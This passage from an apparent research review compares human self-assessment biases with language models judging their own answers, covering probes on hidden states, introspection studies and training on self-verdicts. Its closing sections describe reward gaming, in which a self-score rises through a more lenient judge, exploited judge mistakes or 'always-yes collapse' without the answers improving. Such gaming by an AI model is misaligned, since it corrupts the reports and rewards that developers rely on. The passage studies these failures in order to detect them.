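Research on job performance measures both kinds of error. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009) pooled 115 samples with 37,752 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between employees' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings of them, or 0.34 after correction. Zell and Krizan list the same 0.22 for a 1988 meta-analysis by Harris and Schaubroeck. In Western samples, employees rated themselves higher than their supervisors did by about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings are normally distributed, the average self-rating is higher than about 63% of supervisors' ratings.

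Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable standard, however. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found that different supervisors' ratings of overall performance had a correlation of only 0.52. If their disagreements are random, even employees who rated themselves perfectly would correlate only √0.52, or about 0.72, with one supervisor's ratings. Correcting the 0.22 correlation for this noise, by dividing it by 0.72, gives about 0.31, so the noise explains some of the poor agreement but not most of it.

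The difference in averages is harder to interpret because employees may be too generous or supervisors too strict, and comparing their ratings can't show which. The same problem arises when a panel of models is used as the standard for measuring a model's self-preference.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people with little skill in a subject also lack the knowledge to notice it, and so overrate themselves the most. As evidence, researchers usually sort people into quarters by test score and plot each quarter's average score next to its average self-rating. The bottom quarter overrates itself by a lot, and the top quarter usually underrates itself a little.

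Random numbers can produce a similar chart. The PsyPost article *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* describes how researchers gave 1,154 invented people random test scores and random self-rankings from 1 to 100. People in the bottom quarter outperform 12.5% of the group on average, but their self-rankings average about 50. They seem to overrate themselves by about 37.5 points, and the top quarter seems to underrate itself by as much. This pattern is an example of regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people at the extreme of one are on average nearer the middle of the other.

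The same arithmetic makes a weak model that votes at random look biased towards its own answers.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs of the effect that regression to the mean would not produce. They had 929 people rate their own intelligence and take a test of visual pattern puzzles. If less able people judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should be more scattered around the trend, and the line relating self-ratings to scores should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither, and concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

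Gignac and Zajenkowski's result may depend on how they converted the self-ratings to IQ scores. Participants placed themselves in one of 25 boxes, which the researchers spread evenly over IQ scores from 40 to 160. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, points out that a person who ticked box 20 got a self-rated IQ of 135, higher than 99% of people. That person more likely meant to be ahead of about 80%, an IQ of about 112. The conversion would shrink the apparent errors of low scorers who overrate themselves and enlarge those of high scorers, which could hide a real effect. Hiller didn't rerun the analysis, and acknowledges that the objection relies on an untested guess about what participants meant.

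Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, did find the effect in 4,429 people born in Britain in the same week of 1970. They combined scores from 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which reduces the influence of luck on any one test. A curved line fitted the data better than a straight one, and self-ratings followed ability more closely among more able people. But the self-ratings came from seven questions with only a few possible answers each, so Hiller's worry about turning rough answers into a precise scale still partly applies.

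Dunning (2022) replied in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, an article in the magazine *The Psychologist*, that the effect survives when researchers measure skill separately. One team asked economics students to estimate their results on an exam, but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses, so that bad luck on the exam couldn't both put a student in the bottom group and make their estimate look too high. The effect was somewhat smaller but still clear. Roytburg and colleagues' control for question difficulty has a similar purpose, but it removed most of the effect in models.

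Dunning's reply includes a compound interest example that is useful for thinking about models. Asked what £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% a year, some people answer £200 instead of £265 because they forget that interest earns interest. They are confident because they have applied a rule consistently, even though the rule is wrong. People with no rule in mind are more aware that they don't know. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest where people hold systematic misconceptions of this kind. A model that has learned a false association is in a similar position when it checks its own answer.

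The blog Replication Index points out that people who make more mistakes have more chances to overlook one. Suppose two students each notice half of their mistakes on a 100-question exam. A student with 20 wrong answers notices 10 and expects a score of 90, which is 10 too high. A student with 60 wrong answers notices 30 and expects 70, which is 30 too high. They are equally good at noticing mistakes, but the second student overestimates their score by three times as much as the first.

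Counting overlooked mistakes as a share of all mistakes avoids this problem. By this measure, models can even show the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests, the stronger models defended a larger share of their own wrong answers, though their errors also tend to be on harder questions.

### What other people know better

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, proposed that whether people or outsiders are better judges of a person's traits depends on the trait. People should know more than others about their own traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because they feel them directly. Others should know more about traits that people badly want or don't want to have, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to be neutral about these in themselves. To test this, Vazire collected self-ratings from 165 participants and had four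 friends and up to four strangers rate each of them.

Vazire compared both sets of ratings with an independent standard. To measure anxiety, Vazire had participants give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and other people counted signs of nervousness in the videos. Participants also took tests of intelligence and creativity. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, while friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for assertiveness and talkativeness, which anyone can observe.

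Later results only partly fit Vazire's account. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 233 14-year-olds and 215 18-year-olds on six abilities. Both the teenagers and their peers judged numerical intelligence and creativity with some accuracy, although Vazire's account implies that self-ratings of creativity should be inaccurate. Among the 14-year-olds, only peers could judge verbal intelligence. A later summary, *Believing in one's abilities*, reports that people often know less than others about their own verbal intelligence but more about how well they understand themselves and other people.

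The accuracy of a self-rating depends on what the person is rating and seems hard to improve. Vazire reports that small amounts of feedback had little effect on how people saw themselves.

### Habits that look like answers

People's ratings of themselves also reflect how they answer questions in general. Some give flattering answers to impress whoever will see them (impression management), while others believe the flattering things they say about themselves (self-deceptive enhancement). Delroy Paulhus developed this distinction in 1984 in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, after analysing several questionnaires designed to detect such answers.

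An audience should affect the answers of someone managing an impression more than those of someone who believes what they say. Paulhus compared scores on the questionnaires when people answered anonymously and publicly. Scores rose most in public on the questionnaires most closely tied to impression management. He recommended correcting personality ratings for impression management but not for self-deception.

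*Socially Desirable Responding*, from the Paulhus Lab, acknowledges a flaw in the questionnaires: the scores don't distinguish, for example, someone who exaggerates their kindness from someone who really is unusually kind. The group has therefore turned to the overclaiming technique, which asks people how familiar they are with a list of items, including some that nobody can truthfully claim to know because they don't exist.

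Acquiescence is the habit of saying yes whatever the question is. A person with this habit might agree both that they are usually calm and that they are often anxious. Researchers can detect it by wording half of the questions in the opposite direction. If all the questions are worded in the same direction, people who agree with everything look consistent.

Acquiescence is one source of common method variance, which Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, define as variation in scores that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured. It causes trouble when a researcher uses the same method for two traits and then asks how closely the traits are related. If both measures have the same make-up, the observed correlation is:

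observed correlation = trait share × trait correlation + method share × method correlation

Suppose diligence and job satisfaction have a true correlation of 0.30. Researchers measure both with a questionnaire, and 30% of the variation in each score comes from one shared habit, such as ticking high numbers. The remaining 70% reflects the traits themselves, with no random error. The observed correlation is then 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.51. Diligence would appear to account for 26% of the variation in satisfaction (0.51²) when it really accounts for 9%. Two unrelated traits measured this way would have an observed correlation of 0.30.

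Real questionnaires also contain random error, which lowers correlations. Podsakoff and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 studies in which about 26% of the variation in a typical measure may have come from the method and similar sources. For personality measures, the trait accounted for 39.1% of the variation and the method for 24.7%, and the correlation between methods was 0.546. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.391 × 0.30 + 0.247 × 0.546, or about 0.25. More than half of that figure comes from the method, even though the total is close to the true correlation.

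The wish to appear consistent is another source of shared variation in self-ratings. People who have answered one question may shape their next answer to agree with it. This is related to commitment bias, the tendency to stand by a choice because one has already made it.

### Which of these have a counterpart in models

For a model, inflation is its average self-score minus the oracle's average, and AUROC or a correlation measures validity. The human figure of 0.29 is weak evidence of how well a model will do, because it comes from comparing different people, while most studies of models compare different answers by the same model. A student may know which exam questions they guessed on and still have little idea how they compare with their classmates.

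The closest human match to P(True) is another part of Dunning's work on financial questions, in which participants estimated the chance that each of their answers was right. To get a model counterpart to the 0.29 correlation, a researcher would have to ask many models how good they are at arithmetic, test them, and correlate their self-ratings with their scores.

Recent studies of models find both kinds of error, though not always together. In Bai and colleagues' authorship test, models' claims to have written a text had almost no validity, but at least half of the models never claimed to have written any. Some common measures don't separate the two errors. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequencies, which doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

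Researchers can also run an experiment on models that psychologists can't run on people. People remember what they did when they rate their own past actions, but a researcher can copy a model's action into a fresh conversation and ask the same model to rate it again with no memory of having done it. When Khullar and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the same leak opposite risk ratings, so at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong.

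Acquiescence is just as easy to test. A researcher can ask a judge whether an answer is correct and, in a separate prompt, whether it contains a mistake. If the judge says yes to the first question for 80% of answers and to the second for 45%, it must have said yes to both for at least 25% of them. A high approval rate alone doesn't show acquiescence, because the judge may have mistaken wrong answers for right ones. The distinction matters when developers train a judge on its own approvals, which can make it say yes more often without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

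Measuring two things with the same method may already have misled researchers who study models. Panickssery and colleagues used the same answer format for their questions about authorship and preference, so a model's habit of choosing the longer summary could link the two scores, just as a person's habit of ticking high numbers links their ratings of diligence and satisfaction. A developer would have the same problem if they checked a model's self-scores against grades from the same model. The remedy in both fields is to take one of the two measures from a different source, such as unit tests for a model's code.

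The parallel with commitment bias is weaker. Models judge an action more leniently when it comes from their own earlier turn, as a person committed to it might. But the models Tsui tested also left errors uncorrected when a researcher had inserted them into the model's turn, so the models had no decision of their own to defend.

The comparison between people and models fails on motive. People tend to rate themselves above the average person, and *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) found that this tendency is stronger in people with higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.34). No one has established that a language model has self-esteem to protect. The models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* switched their preferences when given a false name, which someone protecting their own reputation would be unlikely to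 do.

A researcher could adapt Paulhus's comparison by telling a model in one condition that nobody will see its self-rating, and in the other that its developer will. If the ratings differed, that would show that they depend on who the model is told will see them. It wouldn't show that the model wants approval, since training on human preferences could produce the same difference without that desire. Self-deceptive enhancement is even harder to test, because the test needs evidence of what the model takes to be true apart from what it reports. The overclaiming technique avoids the question of motive, and a researcher could use it on a model with almost no changes.

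The remedy for inaccurate self-ratings depends on their cause. Zell and Krizan suggest that people might judge themselves more accurately if they felt more secure in their self-worth or had to answer to others for their ratings. Neither would help a model that has learned a false fact. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models in another family. This resembles Vazire's finding that friends judge a person's intelligence better than the person does. But Vazire attributes the friends' advantage to people's own stake in the result, and a model's self-check can fail without any such stake.

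Vazire also found that people know more about their own anxiety than their friends do. This advantage depends on access to something their friends can't see. A model's hidden states could give it a similar advantage over an outside judge, but only if they contain information about its mistakes that its text doesn't.

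## What a probe on hidden states reads: correctness or the model's own opinion

A probe can use more than the text of an answer, but it learns only what separates the right answers in its training set from the wrong ones. That might be a signal of the truth, or it might be the model's opinion of its own answer, the difficulty of the question or the length of the reply, since all of these tend to correlate with correctness. If a developer adds a probe to a prompted verdict, a probe that has learned the model's opinion will approve the same mistakes as the verdict.

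Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can learn to predict whether they can answer a question correctly. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements. Linear probes have since become the usual method.

### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe is a linear probe trained on a model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Its input is often the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Researchers call the probe's list of coefficients a direction.

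The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The direction would be (2, −1). A new answer with the hidden state (3, 2) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, and one with (1, 1) would score 1, so the probe would rate the first as more likely to be right. Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts the coefficients until they predict the labels as well as possible.

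A fair test of a direction excludes any questions used to fit it, and this is easy to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that scores in an earlier paper on the same model were too high because examples built from the same source item appeared in both the training and the test data.

Even a clean test doesn't show what the probe has learned. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format. On one task, in which models wrote logical conclusions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 for a model with 4 billion weights, while the probe reached 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone.

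*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, and made them 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. The paper gives a reason to expect this. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must encode that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the hidden states may not encode it.

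### When the model and the answer key disagree

Suppose a model's verdicts on its own answers are right 850 times out of 1,000. A probe that only reproduced those verdicts would also be right 850 times, so its accuracy would not show whether it had learned to detect correctness or the model's opinion. Lu therefore tested probes on the answers the model had misjudged.

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model in a new turn whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model was confident about both answers, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30%.

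This produces four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

The critical comparison is between right answers that the model judges wrong (B) and wrong answers that it judges right (C). A direction that tracks the truth should score B above C, while one that tracks the model's opinion should score C above B. The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the model is asked whether the answer is correct.

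Lu calculates three directions. In these formulas, each letter stands for the average hidden state of that group:

mixed direction = A − D

self-judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The correctness direction compares right answers with wrong ones while keeping the model's verdict the same. The self-judgement direction compares answers the model endorses with answers it rejects while keeping correctness the same. The mixed direction is the sum of these two. It compares right answers the model endorses with wrong answers it rejects, so correctness and the model's verdict change together.

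To see how the mixed direction can mislead, suppose that being right adds (1, 1) to a hidden state and being wrong subtracts it, while endorsement adds (0, 3) and rejection subtracts it. The averages are then A = (1, 4) for right answers the model endorses, B = (1, −2) for right answers it rejects, C = (−1, 2) for wrong answers it endorses, and D = (−1, −4) for wrong answers it rejects. The mixed direction is (2, 8). It gives A a score of 34 and D a score of −34, so it seems to work very well when the model judges its answers correctly. But it gives B −14 and C 14, so it ranks wrong answers the model endorses above right answers it rejects.

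In the main test, Lu fitted the directions on one kind of question and applied them to groups B and C from the other kind. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the middle and later layers. The last column is for a direction fitted the usual way, by subtracting the average of all wrong answers from the average of all right answers, without using the model's verdicts.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, ranking endorsed answers first | Correctness direction, ranking right answers first | Ordinary direction, ranking right answers first |
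|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

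The self-judgement direction worked in all eight tests. The other two directions, both fitted to find right answers, ranked the endorsed wrong answers first more than half the time in every test. Results were similar on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu inserted the answers instead of letting the models write them. Across 16 tests, the self-judgement direction scored 0.54 to 0.82 and the correctness direction 0.21 to 0.49.

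A change of subject is only part of the problem. When Lu fitted and tested the correctness direction on different questions of the same kind, it beat chance in just one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics (0.69). The formula for the correctness direction is meant to cancel out the verdict, but it does so only in the estimate of the direction. The scores can still depend on the verdict if the effects of correctness and the verdict overlap. In the example above, the correctness direction is (2, 2), which exactly matches the effect of being right. It still gives B a score of −2 and C a score of 2, because endorsement changes one of the same numbers by a larger amount.

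Lu also checked several simpler explanations for the gap between the self-judgement and correctness directions. The gap remained in the main tests after controlling for the length of the answers and the probability the model assigned to them. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, it also remained when the model had to answer X or Y instead of yes or no, with the meanings of the letters swapped halfway, so a habit of saying yes doesn't explain it.

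Lu selected these cases, however, and doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary output. The study left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, and every answer the model was unsure about. For OLMo-3-7B on mathematics, only 362 of 1,584 pairs passed the confidence filter. The results also apply only to simple directions based on averages, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. A more flexible probe fitted to the task might do better.

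The probe's AUROC of 0.30 on these cases is higher than the verdict's, which is 0 because the verdict is wrong about every answer in groups B and C. The probe partly reflects the model's opinion, but it isn't an exact copy.

Other work gives mixed evidence on how closely probes follow a model's opinion. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user replied. The probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. The same paper cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a probe for accuracy and the direction behind a model's stated confidence were nearly at right angles. The two results may be compatible, since a model can keep an answer and still state a confidence that has little to do with it.

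### Using another model's hidden states

A probe that tracks correctness may still measure nothing specific to the model. If hidden states mostly reflect how difficult a question is, another model's hidden states would work just as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman et al., 2025) proposes a strict standard under which a process counts as introspection only if it yields more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. By this standard, a patient who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

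They applied the standard to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote a sentence and then guessed whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the setting, they nearly always guessed "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their guesses about themselves were no better than other models' guesses about them.

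Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made a similar comparison for correctness, using probes instead of the models' own reports. To predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as those models processed the same question. All the probes used Llama's results as labels. They then repeated this with Qwen and Gemma as the model to predict. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question, so the probes predict success before the model has written anything.

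On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage over other models' hidden states. In mathematics, the other models' were just as useful. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe was clearly ahead. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they seem to be more informative in general, not only about Gemma.

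However, agreement between the models could hide an advantage. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If a probe on Gemma's hidden states predicted Gemma's own results perfectly, it would also predict Llama's results correctly on about 80% of factual questions, without containing any information about Llama, and would be wrong on all the others.

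Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could have learned to predict the other model's result and reverse it. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but they still gave no advantage in mathematics.

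The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − other AUROC) / (1 − other AUROC)

If another model's hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own gave 0.525, the share would be 5%. When a further test added the larger Qwen3-32B as a competitor, the three original models had AUROC advantages of 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine advantages remained statistically significant. The reported shares imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Using the best layer instead of averaging over layers increased the advantage to between 0.03 and 0.08.

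Even this may overstate what a developer would gain. On questions where the models disagree, any sign that Gemma will succeed is a sign that Llama will fail, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states may predict Llama's success badly because it picks up signs of Gemma's. That would still be evidence that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but part of the measured advantage would come from the outside probe getting worse rather than from the model's own probe being good.

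The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense because whether a model has learned a particular fact depends on its training, while a difficult calculation is likely to be difficult for any similar model. The factual advantage was also absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. Familiar topics explain much of the rest. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

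Ashuach and colleagues' results are about predictions made before the model answers. Such a probe can be used to flag questions the model will probably get wrong, but it can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

### Reading the same words

A developer could also train a separate model to predict correctness from the visible text. Kirin compared this approach with a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights. Ouro is a looped model, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, producing a set of hidden states on each pass.

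The main task was to judge whether statements in logic puzzles were true, false or unknown. An earlier version of the study used the text up to the line marked as the final answer, and described the probe's predictions as made before the answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the usable answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. The new version uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes cases that have already stated an answer by then.

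The probe predicted from those tokens whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model that Kirin trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, reached 0.770. But classifiers that read only the text were less dependable. A second one, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached only 0.552. When Kirin graded each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

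Puzzle difficulty explains part of the probe's success. On 1,164 further puzzles, the hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.683. Token probabilities combined with facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof, gave 0.681. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the improvement was uncertain enough that it could be zero.

To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. Both seem to have detected haste. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The same comparison gave 53% on school mathematics problems and 57% on a related Ouro model, neither clearly different from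 chance.

The probe was still useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Kirin ran it on the reasoning up to the final-answer line and kept the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% of them were right, compared with 88.4% when using only length and token probabilities. Once four answers to the same question were complete, the probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable to a method that used their agreement, length and probabilities, along with facts about the question, though the probe gives a score earlier.

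### When a probe adds to a verdict

A probe looks most impressive when the model's own answers are uninformative. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid, and the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

But most of that information was also in the model's token probabilities. Subtracting the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES" gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The difference was always positive, so the model always said yes, but it was larger for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the logits'. A developer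 who can see token probabilities should therefore try a better cut-off before training a probe.

A probe cannot recover a judgement that the model never made. When the same small model had to work out where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, its logits (0.54) and a probe (0.58) both scored close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the logits 0.59.

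One way to keep a probe from copying the model's verdict is to train it to predict whether that verdict is right. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, did this with Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No", and unit tests showed which verdicts were right. The table compares the AUROC of the probe with the AUROC of the probability the model gave its verdict. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

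| Where the probe was trained and tested | Qwen3-Coder, confidence | Qwen3-Coder, probe | gpt-oss, confidence | gpt-oss, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Different programming language | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The probe was clearly better on familiar kinds of code, lost much of its lead in a new programming language, and was close to chance on a new benchmark. To make it more robust, Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They swapped parts of the hidden state between two programs until the verdicts swapped too, then trained a probe on just the six dimensions responsible. This raised the AUROC in a new language from 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder but gave no improvement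 for gpt-oss. The probes were better at finding problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable than at finding the wrong verdicts within one problem, where the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder in a new language was only about 0.62.

These comparisons may make the probes look better than they are, because the models had to judge without reasoning first. For gpt-oss, reasoning would have taken about 1,100 extra tokens per program. A probe takes far less compute, so it could be used to choose which programs the model should check with reasoning.

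If a developer already asks the model for a verdict, the most useful test of a probe is whether it can tell right from wrong among the answers the model endorses. Suppose the model endorses 700 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A probe that only repeats the verdict will do no better than chance at ranking the 600 right answers above the 100 wrong ones. Lu's results suggest that a probe can do slightly better. When Lu compared answers to the same question across all four groups, scores on the correctness direction rose with correctness in every test, but they rose two to four times as much with endorsement. The coefficients imply that, among endorsed answers, the right ones also scored higher on average, though in some tests the difference was tiny.

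A probe trained on the same kind of task may catch more of the model's errors. In the logic experiment, Qwen3-4B misjudged 82 conclusions, and a probe trained on other proofs classified 63% of them correctly. Developers need an answer key for at least a sample of the task to test whether a probe does this, so a probe makes most sense when they can check some of the outputs but not all of them.

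## Training a model on its own verdicts or confidence

When developers train a model on its own scores, each update can change the judge as well as the answers, so the reward can rise without the answers improving.

### What the training maximises

Training on a self-score tries to raise the average score that a model gives its own answers. For one question, that average is:

J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

The sum covers every possible answer y. π(y) is the probability that the model writes the answer, r(y) is the score the model gives it, and both depend on the model's weights. The training program changes the weights along the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction that raises J fastest. By the product rule, the gradient has two terms:

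∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇r(y)

The first term changes how often the model writes each answer. The second changes the score of an answer that stays the same.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its judge scores correct answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5. The average score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model learns to answer correctly 70% of the time, the average rises to 0.78. It also rises to 0.78 if the judge starts scoring wrong answers 0.6, even though the model's answers have not improved. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL* that the objective does not favour the first change over the second.

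Many training methods leave out the second term. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant, which makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for answers to the same question. GRPO treats each score as a fixed number and does not account for how the weights produced it.

Training can still change the judge when the update leaves out the second term. If an update changes the weights by Δθ, the score of any fixed answer changes by about ∇r(y) · Δθ, even if ∇r(y) played no part in the update. This change is rarely zero when the judge and generator share weights. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured the effect in image generators, using a fixed set of good and bad outputs for the same prompts. During training, a judge that shared the generator's weights got worse at ranking the good outputs above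 the bad ones, while a frozen judge's ranking necessarily stayed the same.

A self-score can therefore rise for three reasons. The model may write better answers, it may write answers that exploit mistakes the judge already makes, or the judge may become more lenient. A developer with an answer key and a copy of the original judge can tell these apart:

| Why the self-score rises | Accuracy on the answer key | Original judge's score for new answers | Current judge's score for old wrong answers |
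|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Answers that exploit the judge's existing mistakes | Flat or falls | Rises | Little change |
| A more lenient judge | Flat or falls | Little change | Rises |

A real training run can combine all three.

### Training on checklist verdicts

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Dash and colleagues tested a more detailed verdict on Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the judge marked as met. If the checklist covers length, format and a forbidden word, an answer that fails only by using the forbidden word scores 2/3.

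The researchers could measure accuracy independently on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, because a program could check the real requirements. The table shows how the choice of judge affected the trained model.

| Judge during training | IFEval accuracy | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% | 0 |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| The starting model | 73.8% | 200 |
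| The model itself, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 500 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 500 |
| Rule-based program | 88.9% | 500 |

Without safeguards, the reward rose while accuracy fell by almost 19 points. Dash and colleagues attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge passes nearly every item. Good and bad answers then get the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. Using the starting model as the judge avoided the drop but brought no improvement. The runs differ in length, which makes it harder to tell how much of the drop came from changes in the judge.

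A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly passed about 28% of the checklist items that the starting model's answers had failed, yet training with it raised accuracy by 10 points. With the same judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists but only 75.1% when the starting model did. A model that writes its own marking criteria can therefore lose much of the benefit of an outside judge.

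The safeguards for self-judging worked as follows:

- The judge voted several times on each item, to reduce random error.
- The model also practised judging. Some of the practice items had known labels, and others came from its recent answers, with its own votes as the labels.
- A penalty discouraged "yes" votes on items in answers that had failed the checklist overall.

Accuracy reached 74.8% with known labels, three votes per item and a strong penalty. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding recent answers to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three to 77.0%. The total gain was about 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 from an outside judge.

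These runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse was measured over 400, so they don't show whether the safeguards would keep working in longer training. Using the model's own votes as labels could also turn its consistent mistakes into training examples, because an item entered the practice set as a pass if at least 75% of the votes were "yes".

### Asking "Is the answer correct?"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a simpler reward. After Qwen3-4B-Base answered a school mathematics problem from GSM8K, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the answer key. Up to this point, using the current model or a frozen copy of the original as the judge made little difference.

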